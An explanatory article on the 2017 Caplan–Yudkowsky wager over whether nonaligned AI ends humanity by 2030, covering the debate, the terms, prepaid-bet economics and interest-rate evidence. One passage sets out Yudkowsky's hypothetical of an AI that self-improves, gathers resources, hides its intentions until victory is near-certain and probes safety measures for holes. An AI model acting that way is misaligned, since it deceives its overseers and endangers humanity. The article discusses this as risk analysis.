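# The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet that AI will not end humanity by 2030

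## What did Caplan and Yudkowsky agree in January 2017?

The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet is a public wager, still open, on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity before 1 January 2030. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks it will not, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI has ended the world by then. Nonaligned AI here means AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and do not control.

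Caplan, born in 1971, teaches economics at George Mason University. He became known for *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), a book on why democracies choose bad policies, and later became a leading advocate of open borders. At the time of the bet he wrote for EconLog, a blog on the economics website Econlib. He thinks people who make public claims should be ready to bet money on them. In a 2017 Econlib post, he commended the "Bettors' Oath", a promise to bet on any public statement or retract it, and compared pundits who refuse to bet with self-proclaimed tennis champions who have never played a match in public. He told the news site Vox, in a remark Econlib also carried, that AI is no scarier than the human beings behind it and that scenarios in which it turns on mankind are "just paranoid".

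Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking. Much of his work concerns "friendly AI", AI designed from the start not to harm people. In his older writing, "unfriendly AI" means roughly the same as "nonaligned AI" in the bet.

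### The exchange of March 2016

Caplan and Yudkowsky argued the question in writing ten months before they bet on it. In a post on Econlib (2016), Caplan began with five forces that had improved human life "so far": industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. He wrote that a morbid person could imagine each of them ending in catastrophe. To judge how likely that was, he would start from the base rate of true disasters, which he said must be tiny, or humanity would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age. He would then ask how long the force had been beneficial and how long people had been predicting doom from it, because a long history of alarm suggests that people are prone to that fear. He was "eager to bet" anyone who feared everything. He wanted those who feared only one of the five to explain why it worried them and the others did not.

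The base-rate argument is weaker than he thought. A commenter on the post, Koenfucius, objected that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity until perhaps ten generations ago. Humanity's survival before then is therefore poor evidence about the risks of new inventions. Another commenter, Chris, laughed at the offer to bet because anyone who won money on the end of the world would be dead.

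Yudkowsky replied on 29 March with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, was that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever AI is not automatically kind. The second was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It does not hate people, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips. It would also have reason to improve itself, gather resources and hide its intentions until it was nearly certain of victory. The third was that AI might gain ability very fast, or end up far ahead of people, or both. The fourth, which he drew from the other three, was that Unfriendly AI is a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

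He also explained why he expected the solution to be hard. Superhuman intelligence would strain a design in ways that weaker systems never do, much as a rocket strains its parts more than a bridge does. The design would have to work the first time, like a probe bound for Neptune that no engineer can reach to repair. And if anything went wrong, a powerful mind might search for holes in the safety measures, as a codebreaker searches for weaknesses in a code.

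In response to Caplan's "so far", Yudkowsky granted that technology had been good for a long time, but argued that rising living standards would not stop an asteroid on course for Earth. He held that a causal account of how the harm would come about outweighs the trend. He thought he had such an account for AI, but not for immigration or industrialization. In that account, the default result was "the destruction of everything in our future light cone", meaning everything that could ever be reached from Earth.

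Caplan (2016) answered the list point by point and accepted more of it than his tone suggested. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and he fully agreed with instrumental convergence. He disagreed with the third statement. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won an earlier debate with Yudkowsky over "foom", a sudden runaway leap in AI ability, and added that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, in ten years. He also rejected the fourth statement. He wrote that humanity is not automatically nice either, and that if dangerous AIs did appear, it would be because governments built them that way on purpose, which scared him no more than the governments themselves. He found no plain probability with a time frame in Yudkowsky's case.

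In a comment of 30 March, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but he declined to name a year. He thought the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, was the hardest thing in the subject to forecast, and he claimed that nobody else had good knowledge of it. Judging by his own behaviour, he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056 counting from 2016. He was firmer about what would follow. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it went on for two more years after a machine could pass for human in an hour of unrestricted conversation.

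### How the bet arose

Caplan and Yudkowsky set a time frame in January 2017, though not because either had returned to the argument. Caplan published the terms on EconLog, and Yudkowsky explained how they came about in a comment on 17 January.

In 2016 Yudkowsky made and lost two bets of several thousand dollars each. He bet that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. By his account, he was both times on the same side as the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, volunteers with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He had lost smaller sums before. LessWrong's *Bets Registry* lists a $25 bet he made that physicists would not have firm evidence of the Higgs boson by 2014.

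In April 2016, Caplan published a list of 22 bets he had made. He had won nine and lost none, and 13 were unsettled. The morning after the November election, Caplan (2016) reported three more wins. He had bet that Clinton would not win, that the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson would not reach 5% of the popular vote, and that Trump would not concede by Saturday. The last win impressed Yudkowsky most, although Trump had nothing to concede because he had won the election.

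It is debatable how much skill this record shows, since some of the wins were close to certain from the start. Caplan had staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next president, and $100 against $3 that American inflation would stay at or below 5% until the end of 2015. Readers of the April list pointed out that investors measure themselves by return on capital, and that a bettor who never loses is probably turning down good bets. When readers raised similar doubts in June 2017, by which time Caplan counted 14 wins out of 14, Yudkowsky replied that winning so many bets meant something and warned them against "being too smart to see the bloody obvious".

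Yudkowsky's idea was that if Caplan always won his bets and Yudkowsky always lost his, Yudkowsky could keep the world safe by betting Caplan that nonaligned AI would destroy it before 2030. He called this an attempt to "exploit" Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own "amazing bet-losing ability".

Yudkowsky was joking, and he took care that the wager not be read as a forecast. He wrote that the idea behind it "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", meaning a considered view of what is true or likely. One remark allows a more serious reading. While he was imagining what benefit to ask of Caplan's luck, his "System 1", the fast and intuitive part of the mind, had settled on the world not ending before 2030 as the most he could reasonably request. That is a gut feeling of danger on a timescale of about 13 years, but he attached no probability to it.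 One commenter, Kevin Dick, proposed a stranger motive, that Yudkowsky saw a minuscule chance that Caplan's bets really influenced events and was buying cheap insurance. Another, blink, doubted that Yudkowsky could give that possibility much weight.

### The terms

Yudkowsky wrote the terms in the first person, and Caplan published them in full. The bet would take effect only if Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 before 1 February 2017, and Caplan had already sent the money by PayPal when he announced the bet. He paid first because Yudkowsky could not use winnings that arrived after the world ended. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200 if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030.

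The $200 is adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index (CPI), so Caplan gets back twice the buying power he handed over. If the index is retired or altered, or goes "totally bogus under the Trump administration", the two men will agree on another index or let a third party acceptable to both decide, so that the sum does not become "ludicrously small or large". If Caplan dies, the money goes to whoever has the best claim to be his heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt only if they inherited more than $200 of value from him. Caplan's announcement of the bet also had to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's winning streak to that end.

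Most of the remaining text defines the end of the world. The "central term", according to Caplan (2026) in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is that the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky pays if people seem to be on the surface as usual and nobody definitely knows of anything resembling AGI having happened. He may not argue that everyone lives in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving them.

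The world counts as ended, and Yudkowsky wins, if two conditions both hold. No biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, and an AGI outside human control is using the great bulk of humanity's "cosmic endowment" for things of little human value. Yudkowsky used that term for the matter and energy of all the stars and galaxies that a civilization starting from Earth could one day reach and use. The worry goes back to his 2016 reply, where he described self-replicating probes spreading from the former site of the Earth at nearly the speed of light and converting every galaxy in reach into something worthless.

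Under the clause, Yudkowsky would not win if everyone had chosen to live on as software in a computer, with a well-behaved AI looking after their interests. Nobody would be walking the Earth, but in his view nothing would have gone wrong. If the facts are ambiguous, a third-party judge acceptable to both men is to give most weight to what is happening to the endowment.

### Who wins in six cases

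| Situation at the deadline | Winner | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| People still live on the Earth's surface | Caplan | Yudkowsky owes $200 in 2017 dollars |
| People survive only underground | Yudkowsky, if an uncontrolled AGI has taken the surface and most of the cosmic endowment; otherwise Caplan | $200 only if Caplan wins |
| Uncontrolled AI has killed everyone | Yudkowsky | None; he has already had his $100 |
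| Someone deliberately used an AGI under their control to end the world | Caplan | $200 on paper, with nobody to pay or collect it |
| A nuclear war has killed everyone | Caplan | The same |
| AI has taken power but left people alive on the surface | Caplan | Yudkowsky owes $200 in 2017 dollars |

Caplan can lose the bet even if humanity survives underground. If the only survivors were a few thousand people hiding in mines from an AGI that had seized everything above, Yudkowsky would win under the wording of the terms, because none of them would be on the surface. If a volcanic winter or an ordinary war had driven them underground instead, Caplan would win, because the cause would not be an AGI.

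Caplan wins on the grounds of deliberate destruction only if a particular person wanted to end the world in a particular way, controlled the AGI and succeeded. Yudkowsky wins if someone builds an AGI because it seems like a great idea and turns it loose, which he remarked in the terms would not surprise him.

If people started a nuclear war, Caplan would win the bet. If a nonaligned AI started one, he would still win as long as anyone survived on the surface, and the commenter Mark Bahner thought some people would. If no one survived and the war also destroyed the AI, nothing would be diverting the cosmic endowment, so the case would go to a judge, but no judge would be alive to decide it.

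The last row matters most for what the bet can measure. Yudkowsky would still owe the money if an AI ran every government and army on Earth and had begun sending probes to other stars, as long as unuploaded people were alive on the surface. He could therefore lose the bet even if he thought almost everything of value was gone. He knew this when he accepted the terms. He guessed that Caplan cared about, and was predicting, survival on the surface, while he described the endowment as "what I actually care about".

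The bet also covers a shorter period than Yudkowsky's fear. In *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that he co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. They do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A catastrophe in 2035 would fit that warning, but Caplan would already have won the bet and collected his $200 in 2030.

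The careful distinction between causes made almost no difference to Caplan, because he could not collect if the world ended, whatever the cause. He described the deal as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he would have been happy to give Yudkowsky the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

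## Why was the money paid in advance?

Someone who bets on the end of the world and wins cannot collect. *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion, illustrates the problem with Alice, who thinks the world will end a year from tomorrow, and Bob, who disagrees. If Alice is right, nobody will be around to pay her, and if she is wrong, she has to pay Bob, so she has no reason to bet however certain she is.

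A prepaid bet gets around this by having the optimist, who bets that the world will survive, pay first. The pessimist keeps the money if the world ends and pays back more if it survives. The table compares the 2017 bet with an ordinary even-money bet of $100, in 2017 dollars and ignoring interest.

| | Ordinary bet | Prepaid bet |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | No payment | Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 |
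| Nonaligned AI ends the world before 2030 | Caplan owes $100, but nobody is alive to settle | No further payment |
| The world survives | Yudkowsky pays Caplan $100 | Yudkowsky pays Caplan $200 |
| Yudkowsky's net result if the world ends | $0 | $100 ahead |
| Yudkowsky's net result if it survives | $100 behind | $100 behind |

If the world ends, Yudkowsky can benefit from the bet only if he has been paid in advance. If it survives, he loses the same amount whether the bet was prepaid or settled at the end. Caplan wrote in 2026 that the pessimist gets "extra spending money during the Last Days".

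### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in "The Apocalypse Bet", an August 2007 post. He had just seen a poll on the date of the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. He thought the poll was worthless and that a market in which people risked money might be slightly better. But an engineered plague, a physics disaster or a runaway AI would stop the market from paying anyone, and even a happy Singularity might make money pointless. He therefore suggested betting on the date by which trades would stop settling or the stakes would lose their value.

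In his example, one trader expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it in 2030. The 2030 believer pays the 2020 believer one ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and the 2020 believer then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold loses its value in 2020, the 2020 believer has received ten ounces and returns nothing. If it keeps its value until 2030, the 2030 believer breaks even in 2025, ignoring interest, and by 2030 has paid ten ounces and received twenty.

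Robin Hanson objected that prices in such a market would mostly reproduce interest rates, and Yudkowsky later added a note to his post saying Hanson had shown why the idea wouldn't work. In *Betting on bad futures* he called the objection "a bit knockdown" and thought he should have just said "Oops" at the time. He was giving up on using market prices to estimate the date of the apocalypse, but two people can still use the same order of payments for a private bet, as he and Caplan did.

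Yudkowsky also took a prepaid bet in 2008, at much longer odds, according to a commenter on Caplan's announcement who used the name entirelyuseless. The commenter paid him $10, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If nobody ever builds such an AI, Yudkowsky keeps the $10, but he would owe Caplan $200. The 2008 bet is therefore about what a nonaligned superintelligence would do, while the bet with Caplan is also about whether one will arrive by 2030. The commenter was sure that any future AI would be nonaligned and that the world would survive it, and doubted only that superintelligence would come at all.

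Believers in a religious apocalypse have received similar offers. The preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture, when Christ takes believers up to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. A columnist for the Independent Institute (2011) offered $1,000 for all the earthly belongings of one group that seemed to follow Camping, but found no takers. The column also described a longer-term deal, in which a believer sells his property but keeps it until the day after the predicted Rapture. The believer gets cash at once to spread his message, and the buyer gets the property on that day if people still need it.

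Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University like Caplan, described a general version of this arrangement in a guest post on Econlib in September 2012. He called it an "uninsurance policy". The prophet of doom collects a premium up front, as an insurer does, but pays out only if the disaster doesn't happen. For $1 today, Jones thought the prophet should promise $2 in twelve years if he could put up collateral (property the other side may seize if he fails to pay), and perhaps $4 if he could not. Those are annual interest rates of about 6% and 12%. When a reader pointed out the similarity to Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal, another commenter, gwern, guessed that neither man was very original and that the idea might be "just economics folklore".

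### Does the pessimist gain anything?

Early payment helps Yudkowsky only if he can use the money, and one critic of the bet argued that he cannot. If he spends the $100, he may be unable to repay Caplan, and if he invests it, he gets to keep it only if the world ends, when investments are worthless. Simon Lermen made a similar point about bets on AI doom in 2026, arguing that a careful pessimist who sets aside the whole repayment ties up double the original sum until the deadline.

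The bet does look pointless if Yudkowsky saves the full repayment from the start. He would receive $100 and set aside $200, leaving him with $100 less to spend until 2030 than if he had refused. Interest would help a little. If he could earn 5.5% a year after inflation, Caplan's $100 would grow to $200 by 2030, but he couldn't spend any of it in the meantime. At 2%, he would need to set aside about $155 at the start, including $55 of his own.

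The bet's defenders answered that the pessimist doesn't need to start saving on the first day. An extra $100 leaves him better off however he divides it between spending and a cushion against bad luck. If the world is still there in 2029, he can earn the $200 then. If doom comes first, he never has to repay, so the more certain he is of doom, the less the debt should worry him. One of Lermen's readers suggested keeping the original deadline for deciding the bet but making the debt payable a year later, so that a pessimist could spend all his savings and use the extra year to earn the money back.

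For a bet of $100, the defenders are right. Most people with a job can find $200 within a few months, and Yudkowsky had about 13 years' notice. The critics have a better case when the stake is large compared with the pessimist's income, or when he lives on savings. He would then have to start setting money aside long before the deadline, and would lose much of the benefit of being paid early. It is therefore hard to make a prepaid bet large enough that losing would hurt.

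Caplan thinks the same logic should apply to ordinary debt. He wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers who took their own view seriously "obviously would so borrow". One of Jones's readers on Econlib had similarly argued in 2012 that a believer in doom needs no special insurance, only debt with a long enough term. Another reader suggested taking out a large mortgage on remote land from a distant bank, with only the interest due until the end, and found it odd that survivalists were not deep in debt.

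Caplan's "obviously" is too strong. Banks seldom make large unsecured loans with most of the money due in 15 years, because many of the people who want them would default. Some pessimists also have scruples about such borrowing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he would be uncomfortable taking out a loan because he expected the Singularity before it came due, unless the lender also understood that this was his reason. His bet with Caplan meets that condition because the terms state exactly when he will not have to pay.

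### Will the pessimist pay?

The optimist in a prepaid bet takes on default risk, the chance that the pessimist loses but does not pay. In *Betting on bad futures*, one participant reasoned that Alice, the pessimist, would spend all her money by the date she expected the world to end, and that Bob, the optimist, would know this and never lend to her. Another added that believing in doom next year is itself evidence against a borrower's creditworthiness. Others replied that Alice could still work off the debt with her "human capital", meaning her skills and knowledge, although she might declare bankruptcy instead.

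In a comment on Caplan's announcement, a reader called Sam said he did not think Yudkowsky especially likely to default, but suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to the idea that AI threatens humanity. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the most likely problem was that either man, or his estate, would forget the bet by 2030 or not bother to settle it. He expected this to affect the bet's value more than interest rates or the chance of the world ending.

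Caplan can tolerate a good deal of this risk. If he could otherwise have earned 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030, so a promise of $200 is better as long as he has at least a 65% chance of being paid. Jones's prices are more cautious, since a lender who accepts $2 on a secured debt but wants $4 on an unsecured one is allowing for default about half the time. Caplan accepted roughly Jones's secured price, with protection against inflation but no security.

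Collateral would reduce the risk, but it can also defeat the purpose of paying early. If Yudkowsky had to leave $200 in a locked account, he would be back in the position the critics described. A house would work better because, as gwern pointed out, the borrower can keep living in it and still have the cash, although he can no longer sell it freely or borrow as much against it. For a $200 debt, the paperwork would also cost more than it was worth.

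For larger sums, writing a promise that a court will enforce may be the harder task. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) provides a model agreement, which bruce published because doubts about enforcement seemed to be holding people back. The template came from a deal in which bruce donated $5,000 to a charity that the pessimist chose, and the pessimist promised gifts in return on two later dates if more than a billion people were still alive. Splitting the repayment gives the optimist some of the money sooner and an early warning if the pessimist stops paying. bruce described the template as the easiest option available and did not guarantee that a court would enforce it.

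Caplan and Yudkowsky had only a "semiformal understanding", according to the bet's terms. The heirs clause protects Caplan against one kind of default. Without it, a man who expected to die before 2030 for ordinary reasons could take the $100, whatever he thought about AI, and leave Caplan with nothing. Yudkowsky had recognized this problem in 2007, when he wrote that such agreements would have to bind a bettor's estate. But the clause has a $200 threshold, so if a pessimist spent everything before he died, his heir would owe nothing.

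Yudkowsky's reputation protects Caplan more than the clause does. The bet is public, and Yudkowsky has spent much of his life asking people to take his word on a matter of great importance, so he would look very bad if he lost and refused to pay $200. He may care little now about his reputation in 2030 because he expects nobody to be alive then, but he will owe the money only if people are alive, and in that case he would have reason to care again. His reputation would be weaker security for a sum he could not easily earn back.

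### Lermen's alternative

Lermen thought that neither side of a prepaid bet had a coherent incentive. In 2026 he proposed that pessimists instead bet on governments adopting policies that make survival likelier or at least delay the danger. His examples were a federal moratorium on data centers before 2030 combined with export controls, a serious agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China, and a federal AI safety law. A pessimist can accept odds on such a bet that other people would refuse, because he will have time to spend the money if the policy passes and expects to die sooner anyway if it fails. The other bettor only has to believe that the policy will fail, whatever he thinks about doom.

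Suppose, for illustration, that a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing, and that a $100 stake returns $1,000 if it does. The pessimist puts humanity's chance of survival at 80% with the moratorium and 20% without it. He then has an 8% chance of winning and surviving to spend the money, so the bet is worth about $80 to him. If he saved the $100 instead, he would have a 26% chance of surviving to spend it, so it would be worth $26. Lermen's bet is much better than saving, but still worse than spending the $100 today. In this bet the pessimist pays first and collects later, so he loses the advantage that prepayment gave him.

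One of Lermen's readers argued that a pessimist would struggle to know which side of a policy bet to take, because money might be most valuable in the middling cases, where policy is good enough to leave some hope but more work remains. If the best policies pass, extra money is hardly needed, and if nothing comes close to passing, it can no longer help. This reader meant money for reducing the risk from AI, while Lermen meant money for personal spending. Another reader pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives the moratorium's opponents up to $100 for blocking it, and ties up money that the pessimist could have used to campaign for it.

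The bets could also distort the market's forecasts. If pessimists bet on a moratorium because they would value money more in a world with one, they push its price above the real chance that it will pass. And the result would not settle Caplan and Yudkowsky's disagreement, because Congress could pass a moratorium against a danger that was never real, or reject one and humanity could survive anyway.

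## What does the bet reveal about how likely they thought doom was?

At face value, the 2017 bet was even money, since each man stood to gain or lose $100. Ignoring interest, its implied probability of doom by 2030 is 50%. A bettor who thought doom had that chance would be indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it, while the bet suits a pessimist who thinks doom is more likely than that.

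The sums that change hands, $100 and $200, make it easy to misread how likely the bettors thought doom was. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this mistake in September 2021, during an online discussion with Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected progress to be more gradual. In the published transcript, Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, and Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think he knew a lot about the "before-end-of-days". Cotra replied that he knew enough to have "strong timing predictions", citing the bet with Caplan. A few minutes later she argued that he must disagree with the superforecasters about something, since he disagreed with them eventually, "e.g. >2/3 doom by 2030".

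Yudkowsky did not challenge the figure at the time. He later explained on LessWrong that he had taken it for Cotra's own guess at his odds and had not wanted to argue about exact numbers. His colleague Rob Bensinger suspected that it came from the Caplan bet, and on 25 November he added a note to the transcript warning that it was not Yudkowsky's prediction. Yudkowsky pointed out that the bet did not imply two-thirds, even ignoring interest, and Cotra confirmed that the unusual format had led her to read 1:1 odds as 2:1. At 2:1 odds, Yudkowsky would have promised to pay back $300, risking $200 of his own to gain $100.

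### Adding interest

Even 50% is too high for most people, because they would rather have a dollar now than a dollar in 13 years. Suppose a pessimist discounts future money at a real rate of *r* a year and would not otherwise borrow. This rate covers only ordinary impatience. The chance of doom, *p*, is separate so that it isn't counted twice.

He receives $100 now. With probability 1 − *p* the world survives and he pays $200 in 2030, which costs him 200 / (1 + *r*)^13 in today's terms. He gains from the bet if

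100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^13

or, rearranged,

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Real discount rate | Value of $100 after 13 years at that rate | Chance of doom above which the bet pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.48% | $200 | 0% |

A fairly impatient pessimist could therefore take the bet even if he thought the world would very probably survive. By the same formula, an optimist who would otherwise spend the $100 at once gains if his own *p* is below the figure in the table.

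The two bettors don't even have to disagree about the probability of doom. Suppose both put it at 10%, but the pessimist discounts at 5% and the optimist at 2%. The pessimist gains if the probability is above 6% and the optimist gains if it is below 35%, so at 10% both gain. A commenter on Caplan's announcement, blink, asked him to state the present value he placed on the bet, because blink thought it was hard to infer much about beliefs with so many variables.

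Money was also a small part of what was at stake. Another commenter, Silas Barta, mocked the idea of proving sincerity on "the most weighty matters of the day" with sums that are trivial next to a person's income. Both men's reputations mattered more than $100, but they didn't stand to gain equally. Caplan can add a famous win to his record if the world survives, while nobody will be left to give Yudkowsky credit if it ends. Yudkowsky did get publicity for his warning in 2017, which he may have valued far more than the cash. Nobody can put those gains and losses into the formula with any confidence.

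### Is it only a loan?

Scott Sumner, an economist and fellow blogger, raised a more serious objection under the announcement. "How is this different from any other loan?" he asked. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" He thought the bet was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to go on record, but without the public debate it was just a loan.

Suppose the pessimist would otherwise borrow the $100 from a bank at a real interest rate of *i*. He would owe the bank $100 × (1 + *i*)^13 in 2030 if the world survives, and nothing if it doesn't. If he takes the $100 from Caplan instead, he owes $200 if the world survives, and nothing if nonaligned AI has ended it. Doom cancels both debts, so *p* doesn't affect which is better. Whether he puts doom at 1% or 99%, Caplan's offer is better if the bank charges more than 5.48% a year after inflation, and worse if it charges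 less.

The same is true for Caplan if he would otherwise have saved the money, since his savings would be as worthless after doom as Yudkowsky's promise. That is why he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, though still "vastly more likely than Eliezer's doomsday scenario". This remark is better evidence of his beliefs than the bet is, because a patient optimist could have taken the bet even with a *p* of 40%.

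By the standards of January 2017, 5.48% was a very good return. The US government sells bonds called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with the CPI, so their yield is a real interest rate. Ten-year TIPS sold on 19 January yielded 0.436%, according to TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Auction Results* (2017). Twenty-year TIPS yielded between 0.68% and 0.78% that month, according to ConvexTrade's *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2017*. A 13-year investment falls between the two. At those rates, $100 would have grown to between $106 and $111 in 2017 dollars by 2030, compared with the $200 that Yudkowsky promised. Caplan was promised nearly five percentage points a year more than TIPS paid, as compensation for default risk and whatever chance of doom he allowed for.

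Yudkowsky could not borrow as cheaply as the US government. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* works through a similar deal, $100 now for $200 in ten years, and finds that it has the same cash flows as a loan at 7.18% with all the interest deferred to the end. Banks make these "balloon loans", but usually only against land. In 2017, a pessimist with a house could probably have borrowed more cheaply than on Caplan's terms, but for one with only a credit card, $100 at 5.48% after inflation was a good deal.

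A participant in a 2022 LessWrong discussion of the bet put $100 into a loan calculator at 6% for 13 years, got $213.29, and concluded that the bet and the loan were about the same. But the 6% was a nominal rate, while the $200 Yudkowsky owes is adjusted for inflation. If inflation averages 2%, he will owe about $259 in 2030 dollars, which makes the bet equivalent to a nominal loan at 7.6%, clearly more expensive than the bank loan at 6%.

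The same participant first thought longer odds would solve the problem, because if Yudkowsky had promised $1,000 instead of $200, most of the repayment would have been a real wager on top of the interest. He then withdrew the idea, reasoning that a pessimist would ignore such an offer and take the largest bank loan he could get. He concluded that bets on the end of the world reveal nothing about belief.

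Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet reveals little about how likely he thought doom was, because plenty of borrowers with no opinion about AI would have been glad to take $100 at the same rate. Promising to repay $1,000 for that $100 would mean paying over 19% a year after inflation. For someone who discounts at 2% and has no other credit, that is worthwhile only if doom is more than 87% likely. Accepting those terms would therefore be good evidence of pessimism, at least if the sum were large enough to hurt, but refusing them would tell us little, because even a convinced pessimist may have cheaper ways to borrow.

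### What interest rates might say about doom

Hanson made the general form of this argument in 2007, when he objected to Yudkowsky's first version of the idea. He explained that an interest rate reflects both when people prefer to have things and whether they expect anyone will have to keep a promise to pay. The two are very hard to separate.

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if interest rates reflect beliefs about doom, bond markets can be used to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to make everyone rich also have less reason to save, because they will need the money less later. Either belief should push up long-term real interest rates, yet real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably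 a long way off, or else that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Caplan's terms show how large the effect could be. If lenders put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%, were perfectly patient and expected no economic growth, they would want $200 back for lending $100 for 13 years, a real rate of 5.48%. Actual yields in January 2017 were below 0.8%. Even if fear of doom accounted for the whole yield, the same arithmetic would imply only a 5% to 10% chance of doom, and impatience and expected growth must account for some of the yield.

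The latest version of the paper dates from June 2026, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarize it as still holding that rapid growth and a rogue AI would each raise long-term real interest rates. In March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

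The main difficulty is that AI can also push rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that rates would instead rise if news of AI progress made investors expect faster growth or more danger.

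Under the simple model, this would oddly mean that each release cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either a catastrophe or a world of such plenty that money stops mattering) by about a tenth of a percentage point. But a catastrophe makes every bond worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the relative price of two bonds due on the same date. The price of ordinary Treasury bonds relative to TIPS did change at longer maturities, so something else must have affected prices too. One possibility is that profits from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and so drive interest rates down. Another is that faster growth would make US government debt safer.

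The theory also has gaps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new kinds of goods that nobody can buy today, people may want to save money for them, and Andrews and Farboodi list such models among those in which interest rates need not rise. This objection affects only the part of the argument about good outcomes from AI.

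A commenter on the 2023 post challenged the other half with an example. Alice has $5 million to spend over 50 years and learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, her best plan at a zero interest rate is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of a steady $100,000. But this raises her expected well-being by only about half a percent, so even a modest cost of borrowing might persuade her not to bother. If millions of investors felt as she does, rates would probably still rise somewhat. For a single pessimist, though, the example is a good answer to Caplan's claim that anyone who believed in doom would borrow massively.

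### Yudkowsky's other statements on timing

Yudkowsky's other statements are a better guide to his views than a bet he made as a joke. In March 2016, he gave a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years. He explained in his comment on Caplan's reply that he started at 8 years partly because he thought he could do very little in less time, and stopped at 40 because he would probably have to make new plans by then anyway. As a reason to distrust forecasts, he said that two years before the physicist Enrico Fermi oversaw the building of the first reactor, Fermi thought useful nuclear power was 50 years away.

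If we ignore those warnings and spread the danger evenly over the years from 2024 to 2056, about 19% of it falls before 2030. At 19%, the bet would be worth taking only for someone with a discount rate above roughly 3.8%. The calculation is crude, and Yudkowsky never endorsed it, but 19% is far below both 50% and Cotra's two-thirds.

Yudkowsky remained reluctant to name dates. In the 2021 discussion with Christiano and colleagues he said, "I don't think I know numbers." In an essay that December he called naming particular years a harmful habit of mind, and worried that any probabilities he put into words would be stupider than his intuitions. He acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI well before 2050. But someone with a median of 2040, for example, could easily think the probability of doom before 2030 was much less than half.

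Yudkowsky's remarks became more urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early December he guessed on Twitter that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". In the same post he wrote that parents conceiving a child then might have "a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029, just before the bet's deadline, so the phrase suggests he saw a serious risk of doom by then, but not near certainty. In a March 2023 essay calling for a worldwide halt to AI development, he described the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get a chance to grow up. A child of that age would reach adulthood in about 2035, so this fear extends beyond the deadline.

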